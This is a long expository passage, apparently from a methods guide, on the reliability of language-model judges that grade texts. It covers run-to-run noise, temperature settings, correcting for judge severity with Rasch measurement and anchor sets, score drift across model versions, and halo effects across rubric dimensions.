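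*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the model, the amount of detail in the prompt and the rating scale. Ten recent reasoning models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. The table shows how far the average rating moved, in points on a 1–7 scale, when only one of these choices changed.

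| Choice | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

For toxicity, the rating scale changed the average score more than the model did, although the paper calls the model the dominant source of variation. Most of the scale's effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the effect falls to 0.07. More detailed prompts that explained what each score meant also reduced the overrating.

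On the exam answers, extra detail in the prompt barely changed the judges' accuracy but made them stricter. False passes fell from 81.3% of their errors under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under the longest. Because the judges were right about 96.5% of the time, this is a drop from roughly 17 to 11 false passes per 600 verdicts. The true error rate may be higher, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' own majority vote as the correct verdict in most cases.

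A team that averages over several judges can therefore treat small wording changes as minor. Changes to the scale, the amount of detail or the method of reasoning can move the pass mark, so the team should test them on each judge separately.

### When repeated runs matter

Run-to-run variation was 7.8% of the total in the Portuguese essays, but Yagubyan (2026) reports a much higher figure in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to random variation between runs.

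The answers were almost equally good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so little besides random noise could make the scores vary. The noise has a variance of 0.359, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have made up only about 8% of the total variance, close to the figure for the essays.

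The 44.7% may also include more than run-to-run noise. Yagubyan's intraclass correlations for each judge imply that noise was about 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini, both lower than the pooled 44.7%. The pooled figure compares variation between questions with all the variation within them, so it probably also counts some differences between the two judges and between the two answers.

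Repeated runs matter most for close decisions. When the two models compared the answers directly, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority of the 50 runs. The average was 2.9% on about half the questions and 23.6% on the rest. A majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but on the closer questions even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. Running every comparison 11 times would be wasteful, so a team could run each one two or three times and save further runs for comparisons where the verdicts differ, or for reports near the pass mark.

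Changing the judge may change the verdict. In *MÖVE*, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between runs of one judge.

### What a temperature of 0 hides

Setting the temperature to 0 is an easy way to make runs agree more often, but it rarely makes them identical. In Yagubyan's comparisons, it cut the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the two answers varied between runs, so some of the remaining disagreement may be due to position effects. The judge in *MÖVE* still gave varying scores with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed, and answer order cannot explain that variation. OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs even under those settings.

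For the essay judges, the temperature setting caused 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model. The judges' average severity differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Even if a temperature of 0 removed all run-to-run variation and changed nothing else, the standard error of a single essay score would fall only from 98 to 88 points.

The real improvement may be smaller still. At a higher temperature, a judge might give a report a 3 on 55% of runs and a 4 on 45%, for an average of 3.45. At a temperature of 0, it would give the report a 3 almost every time, which is 0.45 points below that average. This moves the error from the run component, which repeated calls can reduce, to the judge-by-report component, which they can't. Messing adds that a model that reasons before answering can take the same early steps in a long chain of reasoning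 on every run and so reach the same score, even though different reasoning would have led to other scores.

A team that grades at temperature 0 should therefore run part of its pilot at a higher temperature to find which reports the judge scores inconsistently.

### From short texts to long reports

Most of these data come from short texts, including single sentences, chat answers, school essays and emails written in 15 minutes. The percentages may be quite different for a 6,000-word report, but a few results suggest that the choice of judge will matter at least as much as it does for short texts.

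Judges tend to disagree more when a task leaves more room for interpretation. In *MÖVE*, the same measure of factual correctness had an alpha of 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced one judge model with another, 4.1% of verdicts changed overall, but 36.5% changed on the 47 most ambiguous answers. Scoring a long report for insight or depth is probably more like judging the ambiguous answers than the clear ones.

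The MindEval sessions, each ten turns long, are among the longer texts in these studies. For all five writing models, severity made up a larger share of the variance on MindEval than on MT-Bench. Sessions by the same model also differed little from one another, possibly because good and bad turns average out over a conversation. If strong and weak passages average out the same way in research reports, one system's reports will have similar true scores, and judges and noise will account for more of the differences between their grades.

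Hardy and Kim also used long, untidy lesson transcripts, but their results do not belong in the table above because they analysed errors in predicting pupils' learning rather than the scores themselves. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably explained only about 15% of the variation in those errors. The 16 models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to expert observers' ratings, and combining the models made the predictions worse.

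## Correcting for strict and lenient judges and for new model versions

Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's strictness, but a team can also measure how strict each judge is and correct that judge's scores. The correction matters when the team applies a pass mark or compares reports graded by different judges or by different versions of one judge.

### How many-facet Rasch measurement works

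Essay programmes can rarely have every rater mark every essay, so they use many-facet Rasch measurement to tell strict raters from weak essays. Thomas Eckes sets out the model in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). Applied to reports, it is

ln(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − β_i − α_j − τ_k

- P_nijk is the probability that judge j gives report n a score of k on dimension i.
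- θ_n is the quality of the report.
- β_i is the difficulty of the dimension, meaning how hard it is to score well on it.
- α_j is the severity of the judge.
- τ_k is how hard it is to get a k instead of the score just below it.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, so all four parameters are measured in log-odds units, or logits. Suppose a report has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0. If a judge has a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1, so the judge gives the 4 in 73% of the cases where it gives one of those two scores. If a judge has a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the two scores are equally likely.

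An analyst can then work out what score a report would get from a judge of average severity, or what average score a judge would give to reports of average quality. Eckes did the second calculation for 18 raters of a German-language exam, who scored essays on a four-level scale from 2 to 5. Two raters had given almost the same average score, 3.45 and 3.48, but one had marked stronger essays. Their estimated averages for essays of average quality were 3.15 and 3.94. The strictest and most lenient raters were 1.23 points apart, more than a full level, despite their training.

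This works only if the raters have essays in common. In Eckes's data, one rater marked two of the essays graded by each of the other 17. Without that person, the raters would have fallen into three groups with no essays shared between them, and nobody could have told whether one group was stricter or had received weaker essays.

A G-study gives a single figure for how much judges vary in severity, while Rasch measurement estimates each judge's severity, with a standard error, and gives each report a corrected score. Linacre writes in *Generalizability Theory* that G-theory aims to reduce unwanted variance and Rasch measurement aims to adjust for it. Linacre also wrote Facets, a widely used Rasch program that accepts irregular gaps in the data. Standard G-theory methods often don't, so Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues had to adapt them in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*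 (2020) to British exam data in which raters overlapped unevenly. Kishore points out that a Rasch analysis does not directly project how reliable a different number of judges would be, so a team may want both analyses.

Model judges fit the Rasch model less well than people do. The usual fit statistic should be about 1, and a common lower limit is 0.5. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, the statistic ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, because each judge's scores on the five competencies were more alike than the Rasch model assumes. Sunkavalli therefore checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order. When every judge has graded every report, plain averages are enough. Rasch measurement is more useful for the human experts who supply the reference scores, because each can read only a few long reports.

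Correcting for severity also leaves disagreements about particular texts. Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings of each summary on each dimension were from the predictions of a fitted model that accounted for severity and difficulty. They labelled a case hard if this distance exceeded the panel's median. For model judges, 74.7% of cases were hard on consistency with the source article and 34.8% on coherence. For human raters, the figures were 50.8% and 57.3%. If the model judges' pattern holds for research reports, a severity correction will leave more unexplained error in their accuracy scores than in their organisation scores.

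### How much severity differs

On the Portuguese essays, the twelve judges' average scores spanned 219 points on the 0–1,000 scale. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team comparing the judges only by correlation would not have seen how much they differed in strictness.

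The human scores came from essay-correction websites, which did not identify the raters, so it is uncertain how far each judge is from a proper human standard. This doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the judges.

The English essays have a better human reference, because two trained raters scored each one. Those raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. A range over eleven judges would be expected to be wider than a gap between two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

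A judge's severity on one task does not reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but in English it scored below the human raters by 19% of the scoring range, about the same as Sonnet 4.6, the strictest judge in Portuguese. The English order is uncertain because it depended on how Sunkavalli worded the rubric, whereas the Portuguese order did not depend on wording. Replacing the five-part Portuguese rubric with a single overall score also shifted the judges' severity, by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

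A judge's severity can also differ between questions in the same rubric. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten survey questions about social media comments that people had already rated for hate speech. The models' standards for disrespect and insult were spaced much like the human raters', but the models set a much higher bar for rating a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. A team should therefore measure severity separately for each dimension, using the final rubric and the kind of report the judge will grade.

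### When severity depends on quality

Subtracting one number from all of a judge's scores works only if the judge is equally strict with weak and strong reports. At first sight, the Portuguese judges were stricter with strong essays. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below, as if they were using a narrower range of scores.

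Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose every essay deserves 500 points, but human raters give scores from 400 to 600 by chance. A perfect judge gives every essay 500. It will look 100 points too lenient on the essays that the raters scored at 400 and 100 points too strict on those they scored at 600, because grouping essays by human score also groups them by the raters' errors.

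Having two human scores per essay solves this problem. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. On two of the four essay sets, all eleven judges still became harsher relative to the human rater as quality rose. The third set showed no such trend, and in the fourth, a set of long narratives, the trend was reversed. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Portuguese figures probably exaggerate it.

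### Calibrating on an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of documents with human scores. The judge grades the anchors, and the team uses the differences to correct its other scores. The two simplest corrections are

mean offset: corrected score = x − (m_J − m_H)

linear equating: corrected score = m_H + (s_H/s_J)(x − m_J)

Here x is the judge's score for a new report, m_J and m_H are the judge's and the experts' average scores on the anchors, and s_J and s_H are the corresponding standard deviations. Suppose a judge averages 7.5 on the anchors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the experts average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the judge gives a new report 8.0, the mean offset changes the score to 6.5 and linear equating changes it to 7.0. Linear equating undoes compression, but here it also doubles the judge's random errors.

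Sunkavalli tested several methods on essays that were not anchors. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchors | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

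Equipercentile equating matches the two sets of scores percentile by percentile, and with 100 anchors it fitted random noise in the sample. The difference between the mean offset and linear equating is too small to be sure it is real.

The error that remains after correcting for a judge's offset is mainly disagreement over particular essays. A judge's squared error is the square of its offset plus the variance around that offset, so the published figures are enough to calculate how much error a perfect offset correction would leave.

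| Judge | Offset | Typical error | Typical error with the offset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error of the twelve judges before correction and the smallest after it. A team that will calibrate anyway should therefore choose its judge by the error that remains after calibration.

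Calibration reduces pass/fail errors overall, but it also creates new ones. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected scores from Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a mean-offset correction with 100 anchors, false fails dropped to 10% and false passes rose to 16%. The total error rate fell from 57% to 26%, which is still far too high for decisions about individual essays. The rise in false passes would be the bigger concern where passing a bad report does more harm than failing a good one.

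### How many anchors are enough

Suppose a perfect offset correction would leave a typical error of s on a single text. An offset estimated from n anchors then leaves a typical error of s√(1 + 1/n). With s at about 159 points, the typical error is 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, which matches Sunkavalli's results. Using more than about 30 anchors therefore does little to improve the grading of single reports.

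Grading more reports doesn't reduce the effect of an offset error on a system's average score, because the error affects every report equally. The offset's standard error is s/√n, or about 50 points with 10 anchors, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100. A developer checking whether a system's average reaches a fixed level may therefore need 100 anchors, even though an editor grading single reports does not.

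Anchors also need to cover the range of scores the judge will use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used 24 anchors to fit a straight line that predicts Gemma 4's scores for machine-learning research proposals from Gemma 3's scores. Gemma 3's scores for the anchors covered only two points of the scale, so the estimated slope was very unreliable. On other proposals, the line predicted Gemma 4's average score less accurately than making no correction.

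### What a new version changes

Providers replace models often, and the audit found a change in severity at all five of the updates it tested.

| Update | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school grades last year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, the average score will appear to fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if the students write just as well as before. A developer who tracks a research system from quarter to quarter could see a similar false decline. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version on 100 anchors removed the decline on average and left an error of no more than about 13 points in 95% of cases.

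It is hard to predict whether a new model version will grade more strictly or more leniently. Sonnet became more lenient at one update and much stricter at the next. Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, and Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap, so adding such facts to the prompt does not replace calibration.

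An update can also cause errors that no offset can correct. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each score, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so someone reading its comments might not have noticed the problem with its scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain this difference, because the human scores were used only to sort the proposals and the comparison was between the two models.

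Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version on a few dozen anchors, with about 200 calls in total, and acting on the most serious problem found.

| Problem | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed work get nearly the same scores | Do not use the new version |
| Changed order | The two versions rank the texts less consistently than two runs of either version do | Rescore the old texts or keep the old version |
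| Changed level | More than 10% of texts move across the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, and the rules may be too simple. On the full set of proposals, all three updates changed the ranking by more than run-to-run noise, including the Qwen update, which they describe as mainly a change in level. That update replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, about 12 percentage points more than a second run of the same version did. A team that uses scores to shortlist reports should expect to rescore after most updates.

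Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a shift. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the other proposals. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors (0.30) than on the other proposals (0.11). Zhang and Yang deliberately chose some very sound and very flawed proposals as anchors, which helps to detect lost resolution, but a random sample of recent reports gives a better estimate of the average shift.

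### Monitoring between updates

A provider may change a model without announcing it, so a team has to rescore some texts regularly. Sunkavalli's monitor uses a paired t-test to compare the old and new scores of the same essays. With 20 essays, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five updates in the table. Detecting the fifth, the 19-point change in Opus, required about 100 essays.

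A standard formula gives the approximate number of texts for an 80% chance of detection:

n ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the score changes / smallest shift that matters)²

If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a 10-point scale, detecting an average shift of 0.5 points takes about 20 reports, and detecting one of 0.25 takes about 80. The test only compares two versions of the judge, so these reports don't need expert scores unless the goal is also to find out which version is closer to the human standard.

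Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, twelve independent monthly tests of an unchanged judge have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a test repeated after every new observation gave a false alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each time the judge rescores an anchor, the program multiplies the total by a factor that is above 1 if the gap between the judge's and the human's scores has moved in the suspected direction, and below 1 if it has moved the other way. While the judge stays the same, the factor averages 1, and the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often it is checked. With five dimensions and two directions there are ten totals, so raising an alarm when any total reaches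 100 limits the overall false-alarm rate to 10%. The observed rate was 3%.

The anchors also help distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product, because a worse product cannot alter the scores of old texts. In Li's simulations, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash set off the alarm in all 60 runs with 200 anchors, but in only 4 of 60 with 50. The smaller set-up also rescored anchors a quarter as often, so the result doesn't show how many different anchors a team needs. A team that grades a few dozen reports a month would find it simpler to run a paired test at each known update and once a month. A significance threshold of 0.4% for the monthly tests keeps the yearly false-alarm rate below 5%.

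### A procedure for long reports

Most of this evidence comes from essays, chat answers and short proposals, which people can grade in minutes. If an expert needs three hours to grade a research report and two experts grade each anchor, thirty anchors take 180 hours of expert time and a hundred take 600. Running a model judge on the same reports costs very little. The procedure below therefore uses unlabelled reports wherever it can.

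1. Draw about 30 reports from the systems and topics the judge will grade, and add a few very weak ones if the sample has none. Six experts grade ten reports each, so that every report gets two independent sets of scores. Rotate the pairs so that all six are linked through shared reports, then correct for differences in the experts' own severity.
2. Have the judge grade the anchors several times with the final rubric, and calculate its offset on each dimension with a standard error. Use the mean offset unless sorting by one expert and comparing with the other shows clear compression.
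3. Set aside about 100 other reports and store the judge's scores for them, averaged over several runs. These need no expert scores. The stored scores are a precaution against losing the old version, as happened to Sunkavalli when the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 halfway through the study.
4. Before switching to a new version, have it grade the anchors and the 100 stored reports. Look for bunched scores and changes in order before calculating a new offset.
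5. Recalibrate, or rescore the earlier reports, before putting scores from two versions on the same chart.

With 30 anchors and a remaining error of one point on a 10-point scale, the offset has a standard error of 0.18 points. A system that averages 0.2 points above a required level has therefore not clearly reached it, however many of its reports the judge has graded. If the decision depends on a margin that small, more anchors may be worth paying for. If the developer only wants to know which of three systems is best, the offset cancels out as long as the judge does not favour one of them, so most of the expert time is unnecessary.

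A fixed anchor set slowly becomes less representative as research systems and topics change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people label about 300 new texts every week, with extra weight on newer products, and retunes the judge when its agreement with the human labels falls. Labeling 300 reports a week at six expert hours each would take 1,800 hours. Replacing five of the 30 anchors each quarter would take 30 hours, and the 25 that remain would link the old set to the new one.

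## Halo, when one impression colours the scores on every dimension

Correcting for severity moves a judge's scores up or down, but the scores on separate dimensions may still reflect one overall impression. If a report gets 8 each for accuracy, coverage and reasoning, an editor needs to know whether the judge assessed each dimension separately.

Thorndike's 1920 evidence for halo came from army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more strongly correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. In a 1981 review, William Cooper distinguished "true halo", the correlation between the qualities themselves, from "illusory halo", the extra correlation that raters add. Only illusory halo is an error, and it is what people usually mean by "halo".

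Halo is hard to tell apart from real correlation between dimensions because good reports tend to be good in several ways. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former management consultants grade 210 reports by three research agents. One expert scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and a second expert checked the scores. The average correlation between criteria was 0.60. The highest correlation (0.74) was between data integrity and the correct execution of calculations, and the lowest (0.45) was between data integrity and format.

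Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities, though they have not yet done a formal factor analysis. A principal component analysis of their published correlations suggests even fewer, since one component accounts for about 68% of the variance. The next accounts for about 13% and mainly contrasts data integrity and execution with relevance and format.

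Part of the overlap comes from reports that failed completely. OpenAI's agent received 35 zeros, all on seven reports that scored zero on every criterion. Such reports raise every correlation between criteria, even if the grader assesses each criterion separately. The experts may also have shown some halo, but with one set of scores per report there is no way to tell how much.

### Telling halo from real quality

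One way to detect halo is to remove the effect of report quality from the scores. A researcher fits a statistical model, such as the many-facet Rasch model, and subtracts its predictions from the actual scores to get the residuals. For example, if the model predicts 6 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and the judge gives 8 and 7, both residuals are +2. If a judge's residuals on different dimensions rise and fall together across many reports, the judge may have halo.

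The model represents each report's quality with a single number, usually based on all the raters' scores. A judge that correctly sees more merit in a report than the other raters do will also have positive residuals on every dimension. Two dimensions that are closely related in reality, such as data integrity and correct calculation, can have correlated residuals as well.

Comparing the judge with human raters partly separates halo from real links between the dimensions. If people grade the same texts on the same dimensions and the researcher fits one statistical model to all the scores, real links should affect both sets of scores. A higher residual correlation between dimensions for the judge then suggests that it has more halo than the people do. Because people have halo too, the comparison can't measure the judge's total halo.

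A more direct test for halo is to copy each report and make one quality worse, leaving the others unchanged, for instance by altering a dozen figures so that they no longer match the cited sources. The judge then grades both versions on every dimension. If accuracy falls by 3 points out of 10 and clarity by 1.2, although no sentence has become harder to read, the effect on clarity is 40% as large as the effect on accuracy. The reverse experiment is also useful, since better headings and smoother prose should not raise the accuracy score.

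Several precautions make this test more convincing:

- An expert should decide beforehand which scores ought to change. Wrong figures can undermine an argument that depends on them, so a lower reasoning score may be correct.
- A control copy with harmless edits, such as synonyms, shows how much the scores move anyway.
- The damage has to be noticeable. If the accuracy score doesn't fall, the judge probably missed the errors, and the test reveals nothing about halo.

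If score changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an experiment with about 32 pairs of reports has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.4 points. Unlike the other methods, the experiment can also detect halo that every rater shares.

### A finding that reversed

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of twelve models on student essays, measured halo with residual correlations. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' residual correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. Those essays had no identified human raters to compare with, so Sunkavalli used the trained raters of two sets of English essays. Their residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on the other.

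Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli decided to count halo as excessive if the judges exceeded the human average by more than 0.10. They passed that threshold by only 0.016. However, the judges and human raters had graded different essays in different languages with different rubrics, so Sunkavalli used 7,700 more calls to have the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters.

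| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher halo. This reversed the earlier result, and the audit found no credible evidence that model judges have more halo than trained people.

This does not show that they have less halo, because residual correlations depend on which raters the model includes. The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the model included the judges. Much of this rise probably comes from how the model estimates quality. Suppose one rater scores an essay two points too high on every trait and the other scores it correctly. With only those two raters, the model overestimates the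 essay's quality by about one point, so the first rater's residuals are only about +1. With eleven accurate judges added, the model overestimates it by only about 0.15 points, and the residuals are about +1.85.

In the joint analysis, "quality" also mostly means what the eleven judges agree on. A human rater who correctly disagrees with them about an essay will therefore appear to have strong halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges requesting the second check only after seeing the first result.

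The audit's test of a remedy is less sensitive to this problem, because it compares the same judges on the same essays. Six inexpensive models scored 125 Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each of the five competencies. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory, and the lower correlation does not prove that the scores became more accurate, because adding random noise to each score would also lower it.

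### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

A judge that scores several criteria in one call may also change its verdict on one because of the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, calls this rubric interference. The text and the criterion stay the same, and the researchers change only the rest of the list in one of four ways:

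- going from one criterion to the full list;
- going from a small subset to a larger one;
- changing the order of the criteria;
- adding criteria written for an unrelated conversation.

The main test compares a judge's verdicts when it grades the full list of criteria at once with its verdicts when it grades one criterion at a time. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no checklists, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the items. All its verdicts matched on only 36% of the conversations, because most conversations have many items. If each conversation had nine or ten items, changing about 11% of the verdicts at random would leave only about a third of the conversations unchanged.

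| Judge | HealthBench, up to 10 yes-or-no items | ResearchQA, up to 8 items scored 0–4 | FLASK, 3 skills scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 22% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 23% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 25% | 41% |

The table shows the share of texts on which every verdict matched. Even with only three skills to score, the larger Qwen models gave at least one different score on most texts. The problem therefore extends beyond long checklists to graded scales like those in most report rubrics.

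The researchers rule out random variation because each judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time on repeated runs. But they generally had the models choose the most probable output at each step, which makes even close verdicts look consistent, just as a temperature of 0 does. Almost any change to the prompt could reverse a close verdict, so some of the interference may be ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

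Interference is also broader than halo, because halo makes a judge's verdicts more alike, while interference can make them more or less alike. The test does not show which verdict is correct, since it compares the judge's verdicts with each other and not with an expert's. If a team adds a sixth dimension to a rubric, the scores on the other five may change, so the team should regrade its anchor set on all of them.

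### Criteria that collapse and criteria that stay apart

Some judges barely distinguish between criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, in which a judge compares chatbots' answers to 500 difficult questions with a reference model's. Four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one call. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

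Correlations that high suggest halo but do not prove it, since the better chatbots may be better at nearly everything. When Feuer and colleagues had the judges score one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. They conclude that scoring all the criteria in one call did not cause the collapse. The chatbots may really have differed mainly in overall quality, or the judges may have formed the same general impression in every call.

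The overall verdicts also don't fit a simple halo. The five scores left 26% of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. If one impression determined everything, the scores would predict the verdict well. A judge can apparently give five nearly interchangeable scores and then a verdict that doesn't follow from them, though some of the mismatch may arise because unreadable replies counted as ties.

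*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found much better separation between criteria. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each criterion. The researchers then calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each pair of criteria, treating the two criteria as if they were two raters.

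| Source of the scores | Average alpha between criteria | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts (median) | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Five crowd workers (median) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

By this measure, the crowd workers hardly separated the criteria, while the judges separated them about as well as the experts did, but in a different way. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency agreed moderately (alpha 0.43), while Gemma 3's disagreed (−0.42). Gemma 3's scores agreed most for coherence and fluency (0.53), for which the experts' alpha was −0.17.

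Alpha is a poor measure of halo, however, because it also counts differences in average score as disagreement, and ordinary correlations would have been more informative. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a median fluency score of 5, and they scored most summaries high on consistency too. Fluency and consistency can therefore agree better with each other than with coherence simply because both sets of scores are high. A judge that always scored coherence two points below fluency would have a low alpha even if one impression determined both scores.

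Haldar and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that tend to be active on summaries the experts rated high or low. For Qwen 3.5, the features found for a criterion in one half of the data overlapped by 83% with those found for the same criterion in the other half, but by only 40% with those for a different criterion. For Gemma 3, the figures were 86% and 62%.

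The models therefore contain information that could distinguish the criteria, but their scores may not depend on it. The researchers selected the features using the experts' ratings, which differ by criterion, so some of the difference between the feature sets comes from those ratings rather than from how the judge applies each criterion.

### What halo does to a total score

Halo also affects the total that many rubrics compute by adding the dimension scores, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Multivariate generalizability theory accounts for this by estimating covariances between dimensions as well as variances.

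For dimensions v and u with weights w, the formulas are

universe variance of the total = Σ_v Σ_u w_v w_u σ_U(v,u)

error variance of the total = Σ_v Σ_u w_v w_u σ_E(v,u)

σ_U(v,u) is the covariance between a report's universe scores on the two dimensions, and σ_E(v,u) is the covariance between the errors. When v and u are the same dimension, these are variances. The total's universe-score variance and error variance determine its Eρ², called its reliability below.

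Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted dimensions. Each has a universe variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, and universe scores on any two dimensions correlate at 0.5. The total's universe variance is 5 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 15, because the five dimensions form 20 ordered pairs, each with a covariance of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the total's error variance is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and its reliability is 15/17.5, or about 0.86.

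Now suppose that one impression affects every score, so that the errors correlate at 0.4. The error covariance between any two dimensions is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the 20 ordered pairs of dimensions together add 20 × 0.2, or 4, to the error variance of the total. The reliability of the total falls to 15/21.5, or 0.70, even though each score is as precise as before.

Teams often report a different statistic for a total, Cronbach's alpha, which is KR-20 extended to graded scores:

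α = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σσ²_v/σ²_T]

K is the number of dimensions, σ²_v is the variance of the scores on dimension v, and σ²_T is the variance of the total score. In the example, the scores on each of the five dimensions have a variance of 1.5, so the variances add up to 7.5.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the total | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Correlation between two dimensions' scores | 0.33 | 0.47 |
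| Reliability of the total | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.71 | 0.81 |

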